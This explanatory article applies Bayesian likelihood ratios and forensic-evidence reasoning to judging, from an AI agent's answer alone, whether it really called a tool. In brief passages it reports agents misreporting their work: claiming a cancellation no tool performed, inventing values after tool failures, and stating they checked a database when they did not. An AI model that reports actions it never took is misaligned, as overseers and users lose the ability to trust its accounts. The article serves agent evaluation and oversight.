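# Inferring from an AI agent's answer alone whether it used a tool

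## What is being inferred, and why from the answer alone?

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a web search, a database query or a file reader, in a loop before it gives a final answer. The people and programs that evaluate agents often have only that answer, and they try to infer from it whether the agent used a tool, relied on its training or made the answer up.

Suppose a shop runs an agent whose only tool queries the stock database. An employee asks how many blue kettles remain, and the agent replies "1,284". A grader (the person, program or model that scores the agent's work) sees only the question and the reply. What can the grader conclude?

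If an agent gives a stock count of 1,284, this strictly shows only that it produced a number of a believable size. The agent may have queried the database, but it may also have read the number in a stock report that somebody pasted into its instructions that morning, recalled it from an old product page in its training data, or made it up. If the grader finds 1,284 in the database, a lucky guess becomes unlikely, but the pasted report remains a good explanation. How much a detail like this should change the grader's belief that the agent used the tool depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the detail is if the agent used the tool than if it did not.

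### How a tool call works

Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* explains that the language model emits a structured request, other software carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The request is the tool call, and the software that runs the model, executes its calls and returns the results is the harness. In the kettle case, the model emits a tool call with the stock tool's name and a product code. The harness, not the model, queries the database and adds the result to the conversation. The model then writes its reply with that result in its context. On longer tasks, the loop repeats until the model stops making tool calls. The transcript is the record of every message, tool call and tool result.

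Nothing in this loop forces a call. Under the default setting in OpenAI's *Function calling*, a model may call no tool, one tool or several, and a developer who wants at least one call has to choose a stricter setting. An agent that makes no call must write its reply from the text it already has or from memory, which here means what a model can state from its trained weights without any tool. (Research papers call this parametric knowledge.)

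A model's training data, and therefore its memory, contains little or nothing from after its training cutoff date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, for example, gives a cutoff of June 2026 for a model released that September. Today's kettle count is more recent than any cutoff, and a private stock database was probably never in the training data. This limits where a correct and current count could come from, but a model can still write a number.

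### Five claims in one

"The agent used the tool" can mean at least five different things:

1. The agent issued a call.
2. The call succeeded.
3. It was the right call.
4. Its result shaped the answer.
5. The answer reports the result correctly.

Each of these can hold while the next one fails, and the reply can read "1,284" every time.

Suppose the agent sends its query without a product code, the harness returns an error, and the agent answers "1,284" anyway. The agent made a call but got no stock count from it. A transcript records the call and its result separately. In the format described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, each request and its matching result share an identifier, and a flag on the result marks an error such as a missing parameter or an unavailable network service.

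A tool call can also go through without giving the agent the evidence it needed. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran three agents on 43 cases with one decisive record made unavailable. The agents acted less often than when the record was available, but they still acted in 46.5 to 53.5 percent of completed runs. Of the 66 runs that ended in an action, 65 included a call to the affected tool, so a grader who only counted calls would have accepted nearly all of them. The experiments do not establish that the agents had noticed the evidence was missing before they acted.

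A tool call can succeed and still be the wrong call. An inventory query might return the count for the wrong product, or cover only one warehouse out of three, and the reply would give no hint of it. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) deliberately created such cases in a simulated customer-support desk by introducing a single fault into each copy of correct scripted runs. In one type of fault, the agent fetches the order a second time when it should fetch the refund policy; in another, it pays a refund without checking eligibility. Four of the six fault types leave the final reply identical to the original, byte for byte. A model that judged only the customer's request and the reply therefore received the same input for a faulty run and its clean original, and it returned the same verdict in all 151 such pairs. A better judge would not help, because nothing the judge reads differs between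 the two runs.

The link between result and answer is harder to establish. Suppose the agent queries the right product and the database returns 1,310 because a delivery has just arrived, but the agent answers "1,284", the figure from the morning report in its instructions. The lookup was correct but did not contribute to the answer. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) includes a prompt for tracing data from one tool call to the next, and its criterion also works well here. Under that criterion, a value derives from a tool's result only if it first became available through that result. This excludes values the user had already supplied and coincidental matches on common dates or short numbers.

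Agents sometimes make tool calls that contribute nothing to the answer. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, describe an agent that was asked what material a glove in a photograph was made of. Before answering, it wrote and ran code that only reloaded and displayed the original photograph. A model without tools gave the right answer on its first try. Guo and colleagues then studied two image-reading agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, across a range of benchmarks. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2 percent could also be solved in at least one setting without them. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0 percent.

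That overlap shows that the tools were seldom necessary, but not that their results changed nothing. To test the effect of the results more directly, Guo and colleagues took finished runs and either blanked the tool's result while keeping the call, or deleted the call while keeping the result. On real-world images, DeepEyesV2 with blanked results matched the full agent's pattern of right and wrong answers on 90.0 percent of problems. With the calls deleted, it matched on 82.8 percent, about the same as with no tools at all (82.9 percent). For this agent, writing a call seems to have mattered more than the result. For Thyme, the result seems to have mattered slightly more. However, both agents could see the picture from the start, and an agent asked for a stock count has no such fallback, so these percentages should not be applied to the kettle example.

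According to *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), Roh and Han found in tool-call logs that text-based agents that retrieve documents also often answer without reading the retrieved passages. When an agent does use a tool's result, the answer can get worse. *ToolGate* (2026) looks at 309 calls in which the agent's provisional answer was right but the tool's output was wrong. After the call, 43 of those answers were wrong.

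Finally, the agent may query the right product, receive 1,248, and rely on it, but transpose two digits in the reply. Or the database may count boxes of six while the reply calls them units. A reply can also include claims that no result supports. In one of Mohammadi's altered runs, the agent follows the whole procedure correctly, then adds that it has cancelled a linked subscription, which appears in none of the tool results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly distinguishes an agent's closing statement, "Your flight has been booked", from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database. Such unsupported claims border on fabrication, which means presenting a value or action as a tool result when no tool returned it.

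A correct answer does not establish any of the five claims. If nobody has bought or returned a kettle since the morning report, an agent that makes no call and copies the report's figure will answer correctly, yet all five claims will be false. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder case. An agent running on GPT-4.1 was asked for the total points scored by Formula 1 drivers over 28 in a particular race. It did the research and solved the task, but it added up the points from memory, although the prescribed procedure called for a code interpreter. Both methods give 46, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the agent used.

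A grader who can show that a returned result shaped the answer has also shown that the agent issued a call and that something came back. Some answers can therefore contain evidence of a lookup, even though correctness alone is not such evidence.

### Why graders lack the transcript

A complete, trustworthy transcript shows whether the agent made a call and whether the call succeeded, because it records each request and its result. Mohammadi gave the same judge model every step of each run and told it to check them one by one. It flagged all 200 of the faults that had left the reply unchanged, and none of the 100 clean runs. The transcript must be complete because a gap can make it look as if a lookup never happened. TonyRedmond (2025) noted in *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* that Microsoft's audit records for its Copilot assistant lacked some data on the files Copilot had reviewed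 until a fix in August 2025. The transcript must also come from the harness, because an agent's own account of its steps is part of its answer.

Readers have to infer tool use from the answer when they have no record of the agent's steps, which happens for several ordinary reasons. Some products hide these steps by default. Feedbagel's *Anthropic's Claude Code Update Hides File Access Details, Drawing Developer Criticism* reports that early in 2026 Anthropic changed its coding agent, Claude Code, to display a line such as "Read 3 files" instead of the file names. Users could still see the details with a keyboard shortcut, but a colleague who receives only the finished answer by email cannot.

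In other cases the transcript exists but the grading ignores it. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) finds that benchmarks for tool-using agents mostly compare the final output with a reference answer, so two agents with very different runs can get the same score. Gritta and colleagues compared seven benchmarks, including GAIA and HealthBench, and found none that scored the process. The length of the transcripts is a likely reason. The GPT-4.1 run on the Formula 1 question accumulated more than 400,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and few people will read that much to check one integer.

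Answer-only grading, in which the grader sees the final answer but not the transcript, also makes some rubric criteria hard to check. For example, Anthropic's sample rubric for a refund agent requires the response to be grounded in the policy tool's results. A grader who can't compare the response with those results in the transcript has to guess from the response's wording.

Outside testers can usually see only the agent's answer. Gritta and colleagues point out that judging the full run requires white-box access, meaning access to the agent's internal messages and tool calls, and a customer or auditor who uses the agent through a chat window does not have it. Some testing software is also designed to work from the answer alone, such as DataRobot's *tool_grounding*, an evaluator that is meant to check whether an agent used its data source but reads only the final response.

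Sometimes the log no longer exists. Claude Code writes everything that passes through a tool to a transcript on the user's disk, but by default it deletes the file after 30 days, and Anthropic documents a setting that stops the writing altogether. A user has good reason to turn the transcripts off, because the files are unencrypted and any password a tool reads ends up in them. On the company's own servers, the standard retention period for commercial customers is also 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Data policies*, and some organizations are offered zero retention. Someone who disputes an October answer in December may therefore have only the answer to examine.

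### Two ways to be wrong

A false positive here means concluding that an agent used a tool when it did not. If the grader wrongly credits the stock agent with checking live data, the shop puts it into service and staff promise customers kettles it does not have. Gritta and colleagues list this among the main risks of agents, calling it false confidence in plausible outputs. Their example is a healthcare assistant that recommends a believable treatment based on an invented rationale, and nobody notices the failure until it harms someone. A false positive on a correct answer causes harm later, because the agent that copied its figure from the morning report passes the test and keeps giving the same figure after the kettles have sold.

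In a false negative, the agent ran the query but the grader concludes that it did not. A bare "1,284" makes this error more likely because it contains no evidence of the query. The developer then loses marks for correct behavior and may spend days looking for a fault that doesn't exist. The developer may also train the agent to say that it has checked the database, which any agent can write whether or not it has.

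Mohammadi's experiment gives some idea of how common such unfounded suspicion can be. The judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 33 of the 100 clean runs, though it was looking for faults of any kind, not just skipped lookups. This judge was one fairly small model, and the number fell to 23 when Mohammadi repeated the test on newer serving software. At the original rate, if one run in twenty were faulty, only about one alarm in eleven would be genuine.

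## How much does one detail in an answer prove?

Forensic scientists have much the same problem as a grader who sees only an answer. They have a trace, such as a bloodstain or a few fibres, and a court wants to know how it got there. Hicks, Buckleton and colleagues (2022), in *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation*, describe the standard way to reason about this, which is the odds form of Bayes' rule. For an agent, the rule is:

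posterior odds of tool use = prior odds × P(answer | tool used) / P(answer | tool not used)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50 percent corresponds to odds of 1 and 80 percent to odds of 4. The prior odds express the grader's belief before reading the answer, and the posterior odds express it afterwards. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of tool use, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. In the stock case, "tool used" means that the agent queried the database during this run and received the count.

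A grader needs to judge both how likely a detail is if the agent looked it up and how likely it is if the agent invented it. The number "1,284" may be as consistent with invention as with a lookup. For this reason, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), the official guidance for England and Wales, lists "consistent with" among the phrases experts should avoid when they have only one side's account.

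### The routes that need no tool

The denominator is the difficult half, because "tool not used" covers several ways of arriving at an answer. An agent that made no call may have:

- recalled the value from memory;
- copied it from text already in its prompt, such as the morning stock report;
- worked it out by reasoning or calculation;
- guessed a likely value and been lucky;
- invented a value with nothing to narrow it down.

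The denominator is P(answer | tool not used). For each route, the grader multiplies the probability that an agent without the tool would take it by the probability that it would lead to this answer, then adds up the products.

This weighting also deals with explanations made to fit the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) points out that someone can construct a rival hypothesis that perfectly predicts any piece of evidence. One such hypothesis is that the agent invented exactly the number 1,284. It predicts the reply as well as a lookup does, but an agent that invents stock counts could have invented hundreds of other numbers, so this hypothesis gets only a small share of the weight.

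How much the first three routes matter depends on the question and the model. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) took the tools away from six open models and found that they solved 69.4 percent of easy tasks, 54.4 percent of medium ones and 15.5 percent of hard ones. The hard tasks included facts about fictional entities and products of eleven- and twelve-digit numbers. One of the easy tasks asked for the MD5 hash of the word "hello". Models may have memorized this 32-character string because it appears in so many programming tutorials and forum posts, even though it looks as if only software could have produced it.

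Reasoning before answering can help a model recall more facts without a tool. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that it lets models recall correct facts they effectively couldn't otherwise, partly because recalling related facts leads them to the right one.

### Checked and unchecked details

Suppose the grader starts with even odds that the stock agent queried the database. Suppose also that an agent gives a specific count 95 percent of the time when it ran the query and 90 percent of the time when it did not. These probabilities are illustrative, and experiments can measure the real ones.

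The reply contains the number 1,284, which the grader has not checked. An invented number would be equally specific, so this detail is almost no evidence of tool use. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the probability of tool use from 50 to about 51 percent.

Now the grader opens the database and finds 1,284. Suppose the record could have held any of 1,000 equally likely values and the agent had no other access to the figure. Without the tool, the agent gives a number 90 percent of the time, and that number is right one time in 1,000, so the probability of giving the right number is 0.0009. With the tool, the probability is still 0.95, assuming the agent reports what it received. The ratio is now about 1,056, and the probability of tool use is about 99.9 percent.

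Checking helps less when the value is easy to guess. Suppose the question was about today's temperature, and someone who knows the city and the season would guess it correctly one time in four. The denominator is then 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.225 and the ratio is about 4.2, so an exact match with the weather station's record brings the probability to only about 81 percent. A detail is strong evidence when it matches an independent record and the agent is very unlikely to have guessed or recalled it.

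The assumption that a guess has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being right needs care, because models do not guess evenly. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78 percent of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52 percent of calls. Other model families favoured different numbers, including 73 and 47. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) computed the probabilities directly for open models and found that instruction-tuned versions almost never choose the ends of a range and strongly avoid multiples of ten.

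If every value in the record is equally likely, these habits change how much a particular match proves but not the overall chance of a lucky match. Suppose a record could hold any number from 1 to 100, and an agent without the tool invents numbers the way GPT-4o picked them. If the record holds 42 and the agent answers 42, the probability of tool use rises from 50 percent to only about 58 percent, compared with 99 percent if the agent guessed all numbers equally often. With GPT-4o's habits, a match on 70 would raise the probability above 99 percent. An agent inventing a stock count may have different habits from one asked for a random number.

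Rounding weakens a match too. *Twelve Guiding Principles and Recommendations for Dealing with Quantitative Evidence* (Balding, Fenton and colleagues, 2017) notes that two items "match" when their measurements agree within a tolerance, which does not prove they have the same origin. If the agent says "about 1,300" and the grader accepts anything within 50 of the record, roughly one guess in ten will pass. The ratio then drops from 1,056 to about 10, and the probability of tool use drops to 91 percent.

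The probability that the agent used the tool drops most when the prompt already contains a copy of the figure. Suppose that an agent that has the morning report but runs no query copies the report's figure 60 percent of the time, invents a figure 30 percent of the time and otherwise gives none. Suppose also that the report's figure is still correct half the time. The probability of a match without the tool is then 0.60 × 0.5 plus 0.30 × 0.001, or about 0.30, nearly all of it from copying. A match is therefore about 3.2 times as likely with the tool as without it, and the probability that the agent used the tool falls from 99.9 percent to 76 percent.

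A grader may not know about such a copy. If there is a 1 percent chance that the agent had the current figure from somewhere else, the ratio falls from 1,056 to about 87, and even a much rarer value would not restore it. Forensic laboratories have a similar limit. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes notes in its guideline (ENFSI, 2015) that the probability of a chance match leaves out laboratory error. The Forensic Science Regulator considers a ratio above 1,000 unlikely for a single observation unless good data support it, so 1,056 deserves some suspicion outside a worked example.

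The copied report also shows that knowing where a value came from is different from knowing what the agent did. Balding and colleagues warn that a likelihood ratio about the source of a trace may have no bearing on whether the suspect was at the scene. ENFSI gives the example of a suspect with a victim's DNA on his hands who says it got there through ordinary social contact. Both sides agree whose DNA it is, so even a huge ratio for its source would not help decide how it got there. In the same way, a grader may be certain that 1,284 is the database's number and still have to ask whether the agent got it from a query or from the morning report.

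### How often the agent calls tools

The prior should come from how often this agent calls its tools on questions like this one, a rate that varies widely between agents. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a web search tool and 500 requests to describe entities, and let each model decide when to search. Mistral3.1-24B never searched, GPT-OSS-120B searched in 30 percent of cases, GPT-5.5 in 32 percent, Gemma3-27B in 92 percent, and Llama3.2-3B in every case.

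The table applies the three ratios from the worked examples to different priors, including the rates for GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma3-27B.

| What the grader has | Likelihood ratio | Prior 1% | Prior 30% | Prior 50% | Prior 92% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A count, unchecked | 1.06 | 1% | 31% | 51% | 92% |
| A matching temperature | 4.2 | 4% | 64% | 81% | 98% |
| A matching stock count | 1,056 | 91% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

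A count that the grader hasn't checked barely changes their estimate of whether the agent used a tool. A matching temperature changes that estimate most when the prior probability is neither high nor low.

The prompt can change the prior probability that a model used a tool as much as the choice of model can. Under a neutral prompt, Llama-3.3-70B made about 4,400 tool calls on the 2,250 single-step tasks in the benchmark that Sun and colleagues built. When they told it to reason first about whether it needed a tool, it described its intention to call one but never produced a valid call. A prior estimated from the first setup would be badly wrong in the second.

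A grader who cannot settle on a prior can try a range of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does this for a paternity case in which a random man would match the child's genes with probability 1 in 1,121. The probability of paternity passes 90 percent for any prior above about 0.8 percent, so the parties need not agree on the exact prior. The stock match has a similar ratio, so the prior needed to pass 90 percent is nearly the same. That prior rises to about 68 percent for the matching temperature and nearly 90 percent for the unchecked count.

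The likelihood ratio does not depend on how common tool use is. This property allows *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* to estimate ratios from test cases whose true answer is known, by dividing the rate at which examiners reach a given decision on same-source pairs by the rate on different-source pairs. A grader can similarly divide the rate at which a detail appears in benchmark runs where the agent had the tool by the rate in runs where it did not.

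### Turning the probability around

The best-known misuse of the rule is the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses P(answer | no tool) with P(no tool | answer). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a blood sample that 5 percent of unrelated people would match by coincidence. If the probability that the defendant is the source was 1 percent before the test, a match raises it to only about 17 percent, not the 95 percent that the fallacy suggests.

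For the stock match, P(answer | no tool) is 0.0009. With even prior odds, P(no tool | answer) is also about 0.0009, so confusing the two does no harm and is easy to miss. If the agent queries its database in only 1 percent of runs, P(no tool | answer) is about 0.086, nearly a hundred times larger. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* gives a more extreme example. If any of 100,000 guns could have fired a bullet, a likelihood ratio of 10,000 in favour of one gun leaves odds of only 1 to 10 that it fired the bullet.

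Reporting a likelihood ratio does not prevent the prosecutor's fallacy. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) describes a recent case in which the prosecution committed the fallacy and explains how it arises with likelihood ratios. For the stock agent, it is correct to say "This match is about 1,000 times more probable if the agent queried the database than if it did not," but incorrect to say "It is about 1,000 times more probable that the agent queried the database." Hicks and colleagues advise checking that the sentence contains "if" or "given" and that this word introduces the hypothesis rather than the evidence.

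A matching detail is evidence of a tool call even if the probability of a call remains low. If a matching temperature raises that probability from 1 percent to 4 percent, it does not show that the agent called the tool, but it makes the call about four times as probable.

### Several details, missing details and wrong values

When a reply contains several matching details, the grader can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the details are independent. Whether or not the agent used the tool, getting one detail right must not make it more likely to get the next one right. The prosecution in the California case *People v. Collins* made this mistake when it multiplied the frequencies of features such as a beard, a moustache and a yellow convertible to arrive at 1 in 12 million. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968, partly because men with beards often have moustaches.

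Suppose a weather reply gives a correct temperature and a correct humidity, each with a ratio of 4.2. If the two are independent, the combined ratio is about 18, which turns even prior odds into a probability of 95 percent. If the reply instead gives the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, the second figure follows from the first, and the probability stays at 81 percent. Likewise, "1,284 kettles, or 107 boxes of twelve" contains one piece of evidence. Dependence is sometimes less obvious, as when correct counts for kettles and toasters both come from the same morning report.

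A missing detail is usually weak evidence. Suppose the agent replies "Yes, we have plenty of kettles." On the earlier figures, an agent leaves out the count 5 percent of the time when it has run the query and 10 percent of the time when it has not. This ratio of 0.5 lowers the probability of tool use from 50 to 33 percent. A factor of two falls in the lowest band of the Forensic Science Regulator's scale, for observations that do not help to decide between the two accounts.

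A tool call can even cause a detail to be missing. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports cases in which a tool returned nothing and the model then abandoned a correct answer it had from memory, replying that it had insufficient information. A missing detail is stronger evidence that no call was made when a call would almost certainly have put that detail in the answer. In an example from ENFSI, a suspect supposedly kicked in a double-glazed window, which should have left many fragments from both panes on his clothes. The examiner finds two fragments from one pane, and must consider the missing glass as well as the match. If the stock agent always prints the time of the record after a query, a reply without a time is good evidence that it made no query.

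A wrong value does not rule out a lookup either. The tool may have returned the wrong value. In another case from *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, a web search retrieved an incorrect identifier although the model had the correct one in memory, and the error ended up in the final result. The agent may also have received the right value and ignored it. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026), GPT-4o answered from memory in 41.9 percent of conflicts and followed the tool's output in 41.7 percent, while several smaller models followed the tool's output in less than 1 percent. Finally, the database may have changed between the agent's query and the grader's check.

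Suppose 10 percent of runs with a query end in a count that disagrees with the grader's record. Without a query, 90 percent of replies contain a count, and nearly all of those counts will disagree with the record. A wrong count is therefore about 0.11 times as likely with a query as without one. If the prior probability of tool use was 50 percent, a wrong count lowers it to 10 percent. But an agent that queries its database 92 percent of the time still probably ran the query, with a probability of about 56 percent.

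## Which kinds of data point to a lookup?

How much a matching detail proves depends largely on the type of data. The type determines which of the routes without a tool could have produced the value, how easily the agent could have guessed it, and what the grader must compare it with. Until the grader makes that comparison, the likelihood ratio stays close to 1 for every type, as it did for the unchecked stock count.

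### Live values

Prices, weather readings and delivery statuses keep changing after a model's training ends, so its memory cannot contain today's value. But it may contain a recent one, and many live values hardly change. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models with multiple-choice questions about US economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. The option closest to the previous month's value was correct for 47 percent of the numerical questions. The Federal Reserve left its target rate unchanged in 78 percent of months. An agent that always answered "unchanged" without looking anything up would be right in all of those months, so a correct "unchanged" is very weak evidence of a lookup, much weaker than a correctly reported rise.

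A value is harder to guess the more it changes and the finer its units are. An agent could often guess a flight's status correctly because most flights are on time, but a revised departure time of 19:52 is one of dozens of possibilities.

The grader needs a record of the value at the time of the run, because it may have changed by the time of grading. Stock exchanges and weather services keep such records, but often nobody records a server's processor load. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) includes processor load among the values that an agent can get only from a tool. If no record exists, the grader can never check an agent's answer of "37 percent".

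An outdated value points away from a lookup. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts wrong answers to questions such as who coaches a team. An answer that names a former holder of the post suggests memory, while one that names a person with no record of holding it suggests invention. Neither is conclusive, because a search can also return an old page.

### Events after the training cutoff

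A model should not be able to remember an event from after its training cutoff, but the exact cutoff is hard to determine. Anthropic gives both a training data cutoff, when the data ends, and a reliable knowledge cutoff, up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these are July 2025 and January 2025. A grader who knows only the January date might attribute a correct answer about an April 2025 event to a search, although it could easily come from memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a single date, April 30, 2026.

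A model's stated cutoff can differ from its effective cutoff, the date at which the knowledge it can demonstrate runs out. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) defined the effective cutoff separately for each source in the training data. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured which month's text each model predicted best. The RedPajama models aligned best with versions from 2019, although their training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues traced such gaps to the large amount of old text in new web crawls and to deduplication software that misses near-copies.

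Later studies estimate effective cutoffs from models' answers alone. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which the scores dropped. GPT-OSS-120B's scores dropped in September 2023, ten months before OpenAI's stated cutoff of July 2024. The model gave its cutoff as September 2021, so asking a model for the date can't replace measuring it. Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped twice. On a scale from 0 to 2, they averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that.

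In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave models only a month and asked about the outcome that followed. Seven of the models with measurable recall had an official cutoff. Five of them lost their recall three to eight months before their cutoff, one lost it at the cutoff, and one lost it a month later, though Jia considers a one-month difference too small for the method to resolve.

The effective cutoff also depends on the subject. Llama-3.3-70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023. Its scores fell sharply in September 2023 on news questions from Pęzik and colleagues, but its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021 on financial questions from Qian and colleagues.

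To avoid false positives, a grader should use the latest date on which anything could have entered the model's weights. If the weights are public, this can be no later than the release date. Pęzik and colleagues consider the release date less reliable for models available only through a vendor's interface. Using the earlier, measured date would count more events as impossible to remember, but an effective cutoff marks where knowledge becomes thin, and the model may still know about later events. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, still scored well during the 22 months between its two drops.

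Developers can also train an existing model further on newer text, so a customized version may know about events that the original does not. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) found that such training raised five of six open models' scores on questions about events later than the new text. The average gain across all six was 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. No article about those events could have been in the training data, so the improvement must come from better-informed guesses.

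The prompt can also supply information about recent events. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026. Willison (2026) reproduces a passage from its system prompt, the instructions that the vendor places before the user's first message. The passage says that Anthropic released two other models on June 9, suspended access on June 12 and restored it on July 1, and includes a working link to the company's statement. Claude Opus 5 can therefore give exact dates for events after its cutoff, and cite a source, without calling a tool.

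Willison notes that the system prompt for Claude 4.6 stated who the US president was and when he took office. Anthropic dropped the statement for version 4.7, whose reliable knowledge extends to January 2026. Both versions could name the president correctly without a lookup, 4.6 from its prompt and 4.7 from memory.

Finally, some events after a model's cutoff are predictable. Pęzik and colleagues rejected questions such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 or Rosh Hashanah in 2022, because anyone with a calendar can work them out. They also note that a model has a 50 percent chance of naming the winner of a tennis match between two given players. Even after such screening, one model earned full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, through guesses or grading errors. If an agent that searches is right 95 percent of the time, a correct answer to a question of this kind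 is about 12 times as likely from an agent that searched as from one that didn't, which raises a 50 percent probability of a search to 92 percent. This is good evidence, but much weaker than a match on a private stock count.

To check whether an answer about an event came from a lookup, a grader needs a dated report of the event, the model's latest possible training date and the full prompt. Unexpected details, such as the name of a previously unknown person, are stronger evidence of a lookup than the event's outcome.

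### Private records and identifiers

A model has almost certainly never seen a customer's account balance or a patient's latest blood test, so an agent that states one most likely looked it up, found it in the prompt, or made it up. Sethi and colleagues built a test of 1,024 questions about such values, all from fictional internal systems, so that no model could know the answers from training.

The chance that an invented value is right depends on which values are plausible for that kind of data. A bank balance to the cent has hundreds of thousands of plausible values. Most healthy adults have a hemoglobin level between roughly 12 and 17 grams per deciliter, which leaves about fifty values at one decimal place. An order's status may have only four or five possible values, and a guess of "shipped" will often be correct.

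A long identifier that matches a private record is among the best evidence of a lookup, unless the agent could have copied or guessed it. Users often supply the identifier themselves, as in a question about the balance of account ACCT-88213-K. Some systems also number their records in sequence, so an agent that has seen order 7730517 can guess that order 7730518 exists.

Checking a private value requires access to the private system, which an outside grader may not have. The grader also has to search the whole prompt, including any customer profile or earlier conversation that the harness adds.

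### Files and databases

Without looking, an agent can guess that a repository has a README file and that its PostgreSQL database listens on port 5432, because software projects usually follow these conventions. Common file names and default settings are therefore weak evidence of a lookup. The exact size of a file in bytes, the number of rows in a table and the wording of an entry in a local error log are much harder to guess. Testers can also plant a unique value in a file and check whether the agent reports it.

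The main threat to the inference is again the prompt, because some coding harnesses insert the name of the working directory and the contents of selected project files before the model starts. *how claude code builds a system prompt* (2026) uses leaked Anthropic source code to describe a prompt with many conditional parts, which the harness assembles for each session. Two runs of the same product can therefore start with different information. The prompts that vendors publish do not settle what information the model had, either. Willison notes that Anthropic's omit the tool descriptions that the model also receives.

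The grader should compare the answer with a copy of the files or database from the time of the run. But an agent that has just written a 40-line script can report its length without reading it back, so a correct "40 lines" would not show that it checked the saved file.

### Code output and long calculations

Assumptions about which results require running code quickly become outdated, but graders often rely on them. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still describes basic arithmetic as a fundamental weakness of language models, but it relies on studies from 2023 and 2024. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, can now do much more without running code.

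*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) measured how well models without tools predict what a program will do from only its source code and input. The benchmark has 400 cases in Python and C++. With reasoning set to high, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the exact final output in 93.0 percent of cases with a short input and 77.0 percent with a longer one. With reasoning at its lowest setting, it got 46.2 and 32.9 percent. The models did worse when they had to give the values of several variables partway through a program. GPT-5.6 Sol's best score on that task was 65.5 percent.

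The number of steps in a program is a poor guide to how hard its output is to predict. One program in the benchmark updates a running total 1,002 times and prints 251,502, but its input is just "01" repeated 501 times. The total after each repetition is 2, 6, 12, 20 and so on, which is n × (n + 1) after n repetitions, so the final answer is 501 × 502. A model that notices this pattern can calculate the answer without working through the loop.

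Some programs have no such shortcut. The benchmark includes 30 inputs for a network-optimization routine from the NetworkX library. The best of seven model configurations correctly predicted 6 of the 60 final outputs and none of the 60 intermediate states. The other six configurations got all of them wrong.

These results give a likelihood ratio for a correct output. The table assumes that an agent that runs the code reports its output correctly 95 percent of the time and that the grader starts with even odds.

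| Correct output | Success without tools | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the agent ran the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short input, high reasoning | 93.0% | 1.02 | 51% |
| Longer input, high reasoning | 77.0% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Longer input, lowest reasoning | 32.9% | 2.9 | 74% |
| Network routine, best configuration | 10% | 9.5 | 90% |

When a strong reasoning model gives the correct output of an ordinary program, that is only weak evidence that it ran the program. The grader also has to know how much reasoning the agent could do. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models answering without written reasoning could not reliably chain more than about six simple steps. OpenAI now has a more capable model than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the success rates in the table may already be too low.

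Arithmetic shows a similar pattern. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested eight leading models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Most added and sorted them almost perfectly, but they could multiply, divide or compute standard deviations well only by writing 5,000 to 30,000 tokens of reasoning per problem. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators but could not rule out hidden tools in commercial systems, so they treat the scores as upper bounds on what the models can do unaided.

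Such operations are still difficult for models inside longer programs. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) identifies multiplying large numbers and computing logarithms as the main limitation when a model simulates code. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) roughly estimates the difficulty of a multiplication as the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits. On this measure, 7,000 × 4,000 scores 16 and 7,318 × 4,926 scores 64, although both involve two four-digit numbers.

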